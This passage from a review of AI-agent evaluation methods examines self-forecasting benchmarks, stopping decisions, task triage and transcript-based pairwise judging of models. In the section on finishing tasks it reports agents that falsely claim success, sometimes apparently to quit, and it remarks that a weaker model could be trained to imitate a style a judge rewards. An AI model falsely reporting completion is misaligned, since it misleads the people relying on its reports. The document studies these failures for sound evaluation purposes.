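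Masson and Hill scored only a little over 320 sessions, or about 50 per model. M5 and M6, which they designed to remove the effect of ability, were unfinished, so the published results don't show that the benchmark separates self-knowledge from ability. For example, Gemini 3 Pro's tiny error on M4 could reflect ability rather than self-knowledge. If its answers were already near the optimum, another turn could hardly change the score, so predicting almost no change would be easy.

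Small samples also make resolution look better than it is. Siegert warns of problems when a forecaster uses nearly as many different probabilities as there are forecasts. If every forecast has a different probability, every f_k is 0 or 1, and resolution equals uncertainty, its maximum, however good or bad the forecasts are. Grouping similar forecasts reduces this error but doesn't remove it, so the difference between Sonnet's 0.12 and Opus's 0.07 may not be meaningful.

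Masson and Hill conclude that developers' models have characteristic strengths, because the two Anthropic models both had positive skill on M2 and the two OpenAI models both had negative skill. Gemini 3 Pro did not fit the pattern they had expected for Google. But if a coin toss had decided the sign for each model, at least two of the three pairs would have matched half the time.

The table has no scores for stopping. Masson and Hill report that whether the forced turn gained or lost points depended on the time budget. The models averaged only 1.3 execution turns, so most planned once, answered once and stopped, which left few decisions to continue.

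Masson and Hill give some figures on why the smaller models stopped. When forced to take another turn, Sonnet, Gemini Flash and GPT-5.4 mini gained 0.76, 2.53 and 1.94 points less than they had expected. They tended to stop unless they expected to gain at least 2.30, 3.60 and 4.79 points respectively. These thresholds are 1.4 to 3 times the overestimates, though Masson and Hill treat the two as roughly equal, which would mean that the models allow for their own optimism. Either the models stopped too early, or their expectations left out the penalty for time. The thresholds exceed the overestimates by 1.1 to 2.9 points, which is the penalty for two to five minutes.

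In an earlier pilot on 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Masson and Hill coached a model to reflect on its work. Accuracy rose from 18% to 24%, and the Brier score improved from 0.305 to 0.271. They take these gains as evidence that self-knowledge can be taught. Forecasting the model's overall accuracy on every question would have scored 0.148 before the coaching and 0.182 after it, so the coached model's forecasts were still much worse than a constant forecast.

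### When everything fails

None of the six models was at the floor, so we can't use these results to test the claim that the benchmark would still work there, but we can test it using Murphy's formulas.

If a model fails every task, every f_k is zero and so is f. Uncertainty is 0 × 1 = 0. Resolution is also zero, because no group of forecasts has a higher success rate than any other. What remains of the Brier score is

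reliability = Σ (n_k/N) × P_k²

which is the average of the squared forecasts. The outcomes have dropped out of the formula. A model that always says 30% gets 0.09, and a constant 0% is perfect.

So the score still separates models at the floor, but only by how low their forecasts are. Suppose one model comes close to solving 20 of 100 tasks, and forecasts a 20% chance of success on those and 1% on the rest. When all 100 fail, its Brier score is 0.0081, where lower is better. That is more than three times the 0.0025 of a model that forecasts 5% on every task and cannot identify which ones it nearly solves. The ability to tell tasks apart would normally improve the score through resolution, but resolution is zero when every task fails.

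Pessimism is worth measuring, since a model that predicts it will succeed on 70% of impossible tasks will waste a lot of its users' time. But its forecasts are also very easy to change. If the prompt said that no model has ever solved one of these tasks, every forecast might fall close to zero, and the Brier scores would then bunch together as the success rates did.

The claim still fails under the Brier skill score. This score is meant to keep models from getting credit for forecasting the average, but it divides by the uncertainty, which is zero at the floor. It becomes erratic before reaching that point. The table shows the scores of two models that never vary their forecasts.

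| Share of tasks solved | Brier score, always 30% | Brier score, always 5% | Skill, always 30% | Skill, always 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.29 | 0.45 | −0.16 | −0.81 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.093 | −0.44 | −0.03 |
| 1% | 0.094 | 0.0115 | −8.5 | −0.16 |
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.0025 | undefined | undefined |

Neither model has any information about particular tasks, yet their skill scores at a 1% success rate differ by more than eight points. With 100 tasks, that row is based on a single success.

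Stopping has the same problem. If further work never helps, the net gain from a forced turn is always −0.01 times the seconds it took. Every stop is then correct, so a model that gives up immediately gets full marks without judging anything. A model that works for 20 minutes first loses 12 points, which shows that it was persistent but not whether persistence would help it on a task it could solve. The other measures are also uninformative. On M4, a forecast of no improvement is always right, apart from the time penalty. M5 compares a model with its own ceiling, which is zero, and on M6 all choices among six unsolvable problems are equally good.

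### Gaps that still vary

The claim is true in one important case, optimisation problems, where a model can miss the optimum every time and still produce answers of very different quality. Suppose a model's answers to four problems are 4%, 8%, 20% and 40% from the optimum. A test that requires the optimum records four failures. But if the model instead forecasts whether each answer is within 10% of the optimum, two of the four are, so uncertainty is 0.25, the maximum. If its forecasts were 80%, 70%, 30% and 10%, its Brier score would be 0.058 and its skill 0.77.

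The forecasts and the stopping test are informative over different ranges, because M2's questions cover only gaps of 2%, 5% and 10%, while the session score keeps changing up to a gap of 100%.

| The models' answers | Forecasts of quality (M2) | Forced extra turn (M3) |
|---|---|---|
| Always invalid, or with gaps above 100% | Always saying 0% is perfect | Stopping is always right |
| Gaps between 10% and 100% | Always saying 0% is perfect | Informative |
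| Gaps on both sides of 2%, 5% or 10% | Informative | Informative |
| Always optimal | Always saying 100% is perfect | Stopping is always right |

The first row includes models that are improving. A model that cuts its gap from 250% to 120% still has a quality score of zero, so the forced turn counts as a waste of time. Self-forecasts can thus saturate at either end, like pass rates.

Masson and Hill say that they can raise the difficulty "arbitrarily", but M2 will stop working once all the gaps exceed 10%. Evaluators could prevent this by choosing thresholds for each problem. For example, if earlier models had gaps of 30% to 80%, evaluators could ask whether the answer will be within 50% of the optimum. Models also forecast the probability that another turn will help. None of the six measures scores this forecast, but evaluators could score it against the result of the forced turn. The forecast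 can distinguish between models however far they are from the optimum, as long as some extra turns improve the answer and others don't.

The benchmark also relies on software that solves every problem within a minute. This makes the gap exact, but a model with access to that software could solve every problem too, as with the program that solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size. For harder problems, evaluators would have to use the best known solution in place of the optimum. The score formula already allows this, since a solution 5% better than the best known one has a gap of −5% and scores 105 before the deduction for time.

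Mixing in tasks that the model can solve also keeps outcomes varied. If 20 of 100 tasks are solvable and no label identifies them, always forecasting a 0% chance of success gets a Brier score of 0.20, and always forecasting 20% gets 0.16. Only a model that recognises the solvable tasks can do much better. But the score then measures how well the model separates solvable tasks from impossible ones, and still doesn't show which of the 80 impossible tasks is closest to being solved.

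### Judging a split before anyone has a solution

Decomposition is the least developed part of Meta-HCH-Bench. The model names one sub-task at a time, and M1 scores the forecast about it, not the choice of sub-task. A model can therefore do well on M1 by choosing sub-tasks whose outcomes are obvious. The benchmark also defines success loosely, counting a sub-task as successful if the model keeps the result as its best answer. A poor result counts as a success if nothing better follows, and a useful intermediate result that isn't itself an answer counts as a failure.

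Optimisation tasks allow a more direct test. An evaluator could run the same problem with the model's own plan, with another model's plan and with no plan, and compare the gaps. If a plan reduces the average gap from 20% to 12%, it has improved the result by eight percentage points, even if nobody has reached the optimum. Masson and Hill report no comparison of this kind.

A failed proof has no gap to measure, so mathematics needs a different approach, such as scoring models on sub-goals that can be checked. In a cyber range, the evaluator writes the milestones once for all models. If each model sets its own sub-goals, the evaluator has to judge the sub-goals themselves as well as whether the model completed them. A model that completes nine of its ten sub-goals has a 90% completion rate, and another that completes one of its two has a 50% rate, but both may be stuck on the same hard step.

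A proof assistant such as Lean can verify that a theorem follows from the sub-goals in a split before any of them is proved. But a model could pass this check by restating the whole theorem as its only sub-goal, so the evaluator also has to measure whether the sub-goals are easier than the theorem. One way is to give each sub-goal to several models with a fixed budget. If they prove four out of five and always fail the last, the split has isolated the difficult part but may not have made it easier.

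The pieces also have to be true, which is hard to know in advance. For example, GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture on sets whose subsets all have different sums. Natural sub-goals for proving it would have been better and better lower bounds on the largest number in such a set. A model could have earned credit for proving several of these, but they could never have led to a proof because the conjecture was false.

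Sub-goals aimed at a disproof would have been easy to check. For example, the set 3, 5, 6 and 7 improves on the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8, because its 16 subsets also have different sums and its largest number is smaller. A program can confirm this instantly. But mathematicians had known for decades how to beat the powers of two by a fixed factor, which isn't enough to disprove the conjecture. A model that rediscovered such sets would have passed the check without coming much closer to the answer.

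No measurements can yet settle how well this works. Przemek Chojecki's *UnsolvedMath* (2026), a collection of 1,146 open problems, records each problem's statement, background, difficulty and status, but no sub-goals. Its difficulty levels can't replace sub-goals because they are subjective and put 662 of the problems in the easiest group. Adamczewski and Bloom counted only complete proofs and disproofs of their Erdős conjectures.

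Evaluators could test splits the same way as forecasts of world events. They would ask models to split a set of open problems into sub-goals, record the answers, and wait until someone solves some of the problems. They would then check which sub-goals were true and which ones the solutions used. At the recent pace of solutions, the wait would be fairly short. A false sub-goal should count against a model more than an unused one, because a split could still be good if the eventual solution took another route.

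## How well agents predict their own success and know when to stop

Masson and Hill's sample was too small to determine whether process signals can distinguish between models. Larger studies since late 2025 have measured these abilities separately. Some have an agent estimate how likely it is to succeed. Others test whether it skips hopeless tasks, stops when its own results indicate that it should, or notices that it has finished.

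If scores on these tests rise with general ability, evaluators could use them to track progress while every model's pass rate is still zero. If the scores instead reflect a separate trait that a prompt or a little training can change, they still help predict how an agent will behave, but they can't replace the pass rate as a measure of progress.

### Forecasts before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt, then tried the task in a separate conversation. Reasoning models had to make the estimate without reasoning, since they could otherwise have solved the task first.

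Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still predicted higher chances of success on the tasks they solved than on the ones they failed, so their AUROC was above 0.5, the score for random guessing.

*Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small models with frontier ones on command-line tasks, also found that every model was overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points because the models' success rates fell by more than their forecasts did.

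The gap between a model's forecast and its success rate partly measures ability, so a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that a stronger model is better at predicting its own success. Suppose every model forecasts 80% on every task. A model that solves 65% of the tasks has a gap of 15 points and one that solves 40% has a gap of 40, though neither model's forecasts distinguish the tasks it will solve from those it will fail. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a model gives higher forecasts to the tasks it solves than to those it fails.

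Both kinds of measure look poor on tasks that agents mostly fail. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. For each task, a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, again after reading the finished code, and a third time with instructions to look for bugs first.

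| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast: before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast: after reading the code | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast: after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC at the three stages | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |
| Brier score at the three stages | 0.33, 0.40, 0.31 | 0.77, 0.65, 0.51 | 0.34, 0.36, 0.26 |
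| Brier score for always forecasting the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

At every stage, each model would have had a better Brier score if it had always forecast its own success rate. Gemini can be distinguished from the other two models by its average forecasts, but the differences in AUROC are too uncertain to separate it from them. Claude's AUROC for forecasts made before starting the work is 0.64, but with only 27 successes, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78.

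### Forecasts while the work goes on

For all three of Kaddour and colleagues' models, forecasts made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than forecasts made after an ordinary review of the code, even though the reviewer had more information. Each difference could be chance, but plausible code may also reassure the reviewer. On a task about a browser's dark mode, the first forecast was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know an exact setting name that it couldn't look up. The reviewing agent raised this to 82% after reading the finished code, but the code failed.

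As a run progresses, an agent's average forecast can move closer to its actual success rate while its forecasts get worse at distinguishing successes from failures. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. Its success rate was 27%, so most of the overconfidence had gone by halfway. But the model became more pessimistic about successful and failed runs alike. Its forecasts fell by 46 points on runs that succeeded and by 38 on runs that failed, and AUROC, which measures how well the forecasts separate the two groups, dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

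Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend in the Claude Sonnet models, which grew more confident as they worked, including on tasks they went on to fail. The study ran ten models on 499 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked for a new forecast after every tool call. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The final AUROC was clearly better than the one after the first step for only four models. The results of the two studies may differ because they used different models and tasks, or because the Sonnet models judged their own work in progress, whereas Kaddour and colleagues used a second agent as the judge.

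Agents that recognise a failing run tend to do so late. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed them one turn at a time. At each turn, they asked the model that had produced the run to estimate a range for the resources it still needed or declare the task impossible. The tasks came from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a search task, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse.

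On failed runs, the models still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Exceeding the token limit counts as a failure, so these late warnings may reflect a nearly empty budget more than any insight into the task.

Even so, the warnings have some practical value. Stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that a model used on failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

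### Choosing which tasks to attempt

A model can have useful forecasts and still make no use of them. In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine coding contracts, each paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. If a model accepts a share *a* of the contracts it can fulfil and a share *b* of those it can't, its average profit per contract is

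profit = $0.50 × (a − b)

A model earns nothing if it accepts every contract or declines every contract, and 50 cents if it forecasts perfectly. If it accepts 70% of the good contracts and 40% of the bad ones, it earns 15 cents.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses. By the fifth contract it was accepting contracts only about half the time, and its profits rose although its AUROC did not. It could already tell some good contracts from bad ones, but it had been accepting too many for this to help its profits. GPT-4.1 was given the same kind of results, barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Profit therefore depends on how cautious a model is as well as on how well it predicts its own success. In general the models acted consistently with the odds they stated, but those odds were wrong.

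Choosing among many tasks at once is harder, because each attempt uses up part of a shared budget. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta (2026), in *TRIAGE*, tested 20 models on this:

1. The model attempts every problem in a pool of 30, which shows what it can solve and how many tokens each attempt takes.
2. In the main test, the model gets half of that total as its budget. Without seeing the earlier results, it writes a plan of which problems to attempt, in what order and with how many tokens each.
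3. The score is (V − V_random) / (V_oracle − V_random), where V is the number of problems the plan solves, V_random is the average for random plans, and V_oracle is the number that a planner with full knowledge of step 1 would solve.

If random plans solve 6 problems on average, the best possible plan solves 12, and the model's plan solves 9, the score is 0.5. Comparing each model with its own limits is meant to keep its solving ability from affecting the score.

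No model was among the best in all four subjects, which were competition mathematics, graduate science, coding and a mix of expert questions. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta cut off each attempt at the number of tokens the model had allotted to it, most models scored worse than random plans. The comparison favors the random plans, which had no such limits on individual problems, but it still shows that models are bad at predicting how much they will write.

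The score is undefined if the model can't solve any problem in the pool, because the best plan and a random one both solve nothing. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta leave such pools out, so the main test has the same limitation as the Brier skill score when every task fails.

### Continuing after a failed check

Agents sometimes stop too early, as several did on the open problems that Yao and colleagues gave them. In data analysis, the usual mistake is to continue when they should stop. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 quality-control tasks built from 15 industrial cases. Before judging a factory process, for instance, an agent has to check the gauge that took the measurements. If the gauge accounts for more than 30% of the variation, or can't distinguish at least five categories, the analyses that depend on it are invalid, and the agent should stop or switch to another method.

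Many of these decision points come in pairs that share the same position in the same workflow but have different data, so the check passes in one and fails in the other. An agent that always stops therefore scores no better than one that always continues. Across 13 models, agents took the right route at 92% of the paired points where the check passed and at 19% of those where it failed.

Lack of information explains only some of the errors. In 272 cases the agent correctly computed and reported the result of a failed check, but in 201 of them it still took the wrong route. A model can have the information it needs to stop and not act on it, and a test of forecasts alone would miss this failure.

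The strict scoring rule makes the contrast between failed and passed checks look larger than it is. It counts running a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves the result out of its report. When certified quality-control experts judged the reports in a sample of these decisions, they found agents right in 50% of cases where the check had failed and 75% of cases where it had passed. Under the strict rule, the figures were 17% and 90%.

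Peng and colleagues then told the agents that a justified stop counts as finishing the task and that invalid work earns no credit. The table covers all decision points, paired or not.

| Model | Correct stops: before | Correct stops: after | Correct continuations: before | Correct continuations: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% | 79% | 82% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
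| Claude Opus 5 | 17% | 25% | 78% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 23% | 79% | 77% |

With the original instructions, Astra and DeepSeek had the same rate of correct stops. With one added instruction, their rates differed by 56 percentage points. In each full set of tasks, the check fails 52 times and passes 248 times, so Astra gained about 29 correct stops but lost about 37 correct continuations, making slightly fewer correct decisions overall. Whether this is an improvement depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. It would be one in a factory where a false conclusion does far more harm than a needless pause.

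### Problems with no answer

Mathematicians also need to notice when a question is flawed. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes 99 problems that its reviewers rejected because they had contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer. A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. The same 11 models also attempted 340 sound problems at graduate or research level, 124 of which no model solved.

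| Model | Sound problems solved | Flaws identified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0% | 2.7% |

GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B solve similarly small shares of the sound problems, but one finds half the flaws and the other hardly any. This is the clearest case in these studies of a process signal separating models with similar pass rates.

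Spotting a flaw in a problem differs from recognising that a problem is too hard, though. A model can find a contradiction by reading carefully, but a sound problem beyond its ability may look like any other. Forecasts on the 124 problems that no model solved would test more directly whether models can recognise when a problem is too hard for them.

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta tested models on pools in which every question was unanswerable, so the right plan was to attempt none of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash left out about three quarters of the questions, and Qwen 2.5 32B left out 40%. Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B left out less than 8%.

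The four models' scores are far apart in these pools, even though none of the questions can be answered. But a model could get a perfect score by never attempting anything. Gemini left out 60% to 79% of the unanswerable questions whether they made up a quarter of the pool or all of it, and a model that dropped 70% of all questions at random would show much the same pattern. The share of answerable questions that Gemini also left out would show whether it was singling out the unanswerable ones. A second measure, the share of planned tokens that go to unanswerable questions, can't show this in these pools because it is 100% for any plan that isn't empty.

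### Finishing a task and reporting it finished

An agent can also do a job correctly and fail to notice. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 simulated household tasks, such as finding an object or turning on a lamp. The agents saw only first-person images, got no signal that an action had worked, and had to end each task with a report. One score records whether the agent reached the goal, and a second records whether it also reported the result correctly.

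Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. When the score also required a report, they scored 37.1% and 17.4%. In half of the tasks where InternVL reached the goal, it never made a report, and usually kept moving around the house until it ran out of steps. An ordinary benchmark would have shown the 20-point difference in the final score but not its cause.

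Other models make the opposite mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 reported something untrue in 69.9% of its tasks, and GPT-5.4 in 54.0%. Among the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress. In those cases, the agent may have misjudged the scene or used the report as a way to quit.

The difference between the two scores shrinks as tasks get harder, because the agent has fewer successes to overlook. On tasks where the agent must first move an obstacle, Claude Sonnet 4 never reached the goal, so both of its scores were zero. False reports can still be counted on these tasks, but an agent could avoid them all by never reporting anything. Forecasts have a similar problem when every task fails, since an agent can score well by always predicting failure.

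### How far prompts and training move the scores

The same instructions can help one model and hurt another. Peng and colleagues reran 32 paired tasks with GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro under five sets of instructions. Stating the statistical rules, without mentioning permission to stop, raised DeepSeek's correct stops by 25 points, to 44%, with almost no loss of correct continuations. The same instructions lowered Astra's correct continuations by 42 points, and any gain in its correct stops was too small to be sure of. A ranking of the two models would therefore depend heavily on which instructions the evaluator chose.

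A change of prompt can also improve a score without making the forecasts more informative. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, prompting the models to look for bugs made all three less overconfident. GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its forecasts by 11 points on tasks that succeeded and 12 on tasks that failed, so its forecasts were lower overall but barely better at telling the two apart. Claude lowered its forecasts by 8 and 16 points and Gemini by 5 and 18, which suggests that those two found some real faults, though the samples are too small to be certain.

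Training has larger effects. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. With every action, the agent stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. The training reward included 1 minus the Brier score of that forecast, so honest forecasts earned the most reward on average.

Hathidara tried four versions of this reward and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between forecasts and success rates across ten groups of forecasts. Training reduced this error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. The agent completed only about 20% of its tasks both before and after training.

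Much of this came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful ones. Always predicting a 5.7% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.054. The four trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so the worst did no better than that constant prediction.

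Training also produced a smaller but real gain in the first three steps, where AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. A control agent trained only to write its confidence in the right format stayed at 0.71. Hathidara compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty, and found no significant change in AUROC (0.61 before training, 0.59 to 0.66 after). The agent had learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not whether a particular attempt was going well. However, each of these same-task comparisons rests on only 7 to 13 tasks, and in a second text game, TextWorld, the agent did get better at telling successful attempts from failed ones early on.

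Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether Sokoban puzzles were still feasible, and its accuracy rose from 25.5% to about 90%. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format. Accuracy is weak evidence for this, because always answering "impossible" can also score well. The much larger Qwen3-235B failed 93% of its Sokoban runs, so that answer would have been right for 93% of them. The true remaining cost fell within the trained models' estimated range only 47% of the time.

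### Ability or a separate trait?

The table sets the evidence for the two readings side by side. Hathidara's study isn't in it, because it compares versions of one model.

| Study | Success on the tasks | Signs that scores rise with ability | Signs of a separate trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barkan and colleagues | 50% by design in the contracts | More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROC | No such trend in Llama or GPT models, and reasoning models did no better |
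| Kaddour and colleagues | 22–35% | None clear | Similar AUROC in all three models |
| Al Nazi and Roy Dipta | Varied, with at least one solvable problem per pool | None clear | Larger models didn't plan better, and reasoning raised accuracy but not planning |
| Lin and colleagues | 7–76% | The weakest model was usually the worst judge | The best model at a task often wasn't the best judge |
| Peng and colleagues | 23–37% of tasks fully correct at least once in three tries | The two models with the lowest overall scores also had the fewest correct stops | All models were within 10–25% on correct stops |
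| Son and colleagues | 6–30% | Weak correlation between solving and finding flaws | GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B |
| Chen and colleagues | 25–58% | The model that reached most goals also reported best | Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B |

Lin and colleagues describe the correlation between task success and the quality of a model's estimates as weak, at about 0.35. That figure pools tasks of very different difficulty. When models are compared only within the same environment, the published results give correlations of about 0.7, both for judging feasibility and for estimating the remaining cost. Most of this correlation comes from Qwen3-235B, which did far worse on the tasks than the other models. Without it, the correlations drop to between 0.3 and 0.4.

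The feasibility score also favours models that succeed often. It averages how well a model identifies feasible tasks and how well it identifies impossible ones. A model that always answers "feasible" scores 43% if it solves 76% of the tasks, but under 7% if it solves 7% of them. As with the gap between forecasts and success rates, part of the apparent self-knowledge is task-solving ability, which the success rate already measures.

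Across the 11 models Son and colleagues tested, the correlation between solving problems and finding flaws is about 0.45, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

These results suggest that more capable models do slightly better, but ability leaves most of the differences between models unexplained. The prompt's wording can matter more than the choice of model. Peng and colleagues' 13 models were within 15 points of each other on correct stops, while one instruction changed Astra's score by 56 points. Hathidara's training cut calibration error by at least 70% without changing task success. A new model could therefore score higher on these measures because its developer changed the training, without being any better at the tasks. Evaluators should at least try several prompt wordings and report both kinds of error, such as needless and missed stops.

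The evidence is thinnest where these signals would be most useful. Kaddour and colleagues, Hathidara, and Son and colleagues all used tasks that models mostly failed, as did Chen and colleagues in their hardest groups. But in most of these cases some attempts succeeded, and the AUROC results depend on those successes. If forecasts carry no information, the standard error of AUROC is about

√[(s + f + 1) / (12 × s × f)]

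for s successes and f failures. With Gemini 3 Pro's 22 successes and 78 failures, that is 0.07, so an AUROC has to be above about 0.64 to stand out from guessing. Narrowing the 95% margin to 0.05 would take about 680 tasks at a 25% success rate and about 13,000 at 1%. An evaluator can find out with far fewer tasks that an agent is too optimistic, but not whether it knows which of its failures were close.

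## Reading the transcripts of solved and failed tasks

Every run produces a transcript, the full record of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use, but a pass-or-fail score leaves out nearly all of it. Two models that pass the same task may have solved it very differently, and if two models fail, one may have come much closer than the other. If these differences reflect ability, evaluators could use them to keep comparing models whose scores have reached the maximum or minimum, though so far the evidence for this is much stronger at the maximum.

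### Recreating saturation with past models

On a benchmark that is saturated today, nobody can check a method for separating the tied models, because nobody knows which of them is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the AI Security Institute and several other institutions, gets around this by using past models whose results on harder tasks are known. The researchers collected results on science, maths, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks and grouped the models by the half-year in which they came out. Each test then worked like this:

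1. The models from one half-year serve as references, and those from the next half-year are the targets.
2. A task counts as saturated if the three strongest references all solve it.
3. The prediction method gets transcripts from up to 100 saturated tasks, but only those in which the model's answer was correct.
4. The method predicts each target's ability on the remaining, harder tasks, which the researchers measured separately with item response theory.

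Weaker models still fail some tasks that count as saturated. If the method's input included those failures, it could rank the models by counting them, as an ordinary score does. The method receives only correct solutions, so any success at ranking the models must come from how they solved the tasks.

The researchers compared four methods. The first measures features of the transcript, such as its length, tool calls and hedging words. The second uses an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes to represent a text. In the third, absolute scoring, a language model reads one transcript and rates the ability of the model that produced it from 1 to 10. In the fourth, pairwise judging, a language model reads two transcripts of the same task and judges which came from the more capable model. The baseline gives every target the average ability of the references.

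### How pairwise judging works

The judge is one of the three strongest reference models, whichever predicts the other references best. The method turns its verdicts into an ability estimate in five steps:

1. For each task that both models solved, the judge reads the question and the two transcripts and picks one. It does this twice, with the order swapped, in case it favours the first or the second position.
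2. If the judge prefers one model in w of n verdicts, the log-odds of a win are ℓ = ln[(w + 1) / (n − w + 1)]. Adding 1 keeps the value finite when one model wins every time.
3. The references are compared with each other. Since their abilities are known, these verdicts give the judge's sensitivity k, the rise in log-odds for each unit of difference in ability.
4. Each comparison of a target with a reference of ability θ gives the estimate θ + ℓ/k.
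5. The final estimate is a weighted average over all references and benchmarks. Benchmarks on which the judge was more reliable count for more, and the references' average ability is added in to restrain extreme results.

Suppose the judge prefers a new model in 30 of 40 verdicts against a reference with ability 0.5. With one added to each count, the log-odds are ln(31/11), or 1.04. If the judge's sensitivity k is 0.8, the new model's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.3 = 1.8. If k is 0.4, the same verdicts give 3.1. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether a sensitivity measured on old models also holds for new ones.

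One of the paper's examples is a question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. The reference model gpt-oss-20b recalled the standard result in a few lines, while GLM-5.2 derived it. The judge preferred GLM-5.2 in both presentation orders and praised its rigour, but missed an error in the derivation (GLM-5.2 wrote that the squares of 1 and −1 add up to 1). Absolute scoring gave both transcripts a 6. The judge correctly picked the better model, but it rewarded the presence of a derivation without checking it. A developer could presumably train a weaker model to write in the same style.

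### Results for 16 models

The main test had 16 target models from late 2025 and early 2026, all with open weights, because developers of closed models usually hide the reasoning. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted abilities.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Maths | Science | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Transcript features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
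| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |

Pairwise judging had an error of 0.26, and the baseline's error was about 5.3 times as large. An error of 0.26 corresponds to a typical miss of half a unit of ability, enough to turn a true pass rate of 50% into a prediction of 38% or 62%. The baseline's typical miss would turn it into a prediction of 24% or 76%.

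The other three methods also had lower average errors than the baseline. But on the main statistical test, which penalises methods for being confidently wrong, only pairwise judging had a significant gain across the four domains combined. Individually, its gain was significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or maths.

The baseline is easy to beat, however. New models are better than old ones on average, so giving them the old average guarantees an underestimate. The paper's published ability estimates suggest that about four-fifths of the baseline's error came from this general improvement. Someone who knew only the new models' average ability, and assigned it to all of them, would have had an error of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, about the same as pairwise judging. (This is approximate, because the published estimates cover all the tasks and not only the harder ones.)

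Nobody knows that average in advance, so estimating it from transcripts is useful. But a low error doesn't by itself show that the judge can separate models of the same generation, which a saturated benchmark can't do. The best evidence of this ability comes from coding in late 2025, when the new models differed widely. Assigning them all their true average would have given an error of about 0.6, while the error from pairwise judging was 0.17.

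Pairwise judging's advantage also shrinks as saturation increases. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference and target solved, its error rose from 19% of the baseline's to 49%. The figure was still only 19% in coding, but it was 118% in science, worse than the baseline. Agents that all succeed at a long task can still differ in many ways, while correct answers to an easy science question are short and similar.

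Judging the models from one six-month period cost $55 to $105, far less than writing a new benchmark. In coding and cybersecurity, judging a tenth of the tasks cost about $6 and was enough to beat the baseline.

### Which parts of the transcript matter

To find out which content the judge relied on, the researchers removed one kind at a time from the transcripts. They used at most 40 tasks for this, so the errors for full transcripts differ slightly from those above.

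| Domain | Full transcript | Without reasoning | Without tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools |
| Maths | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools |
| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

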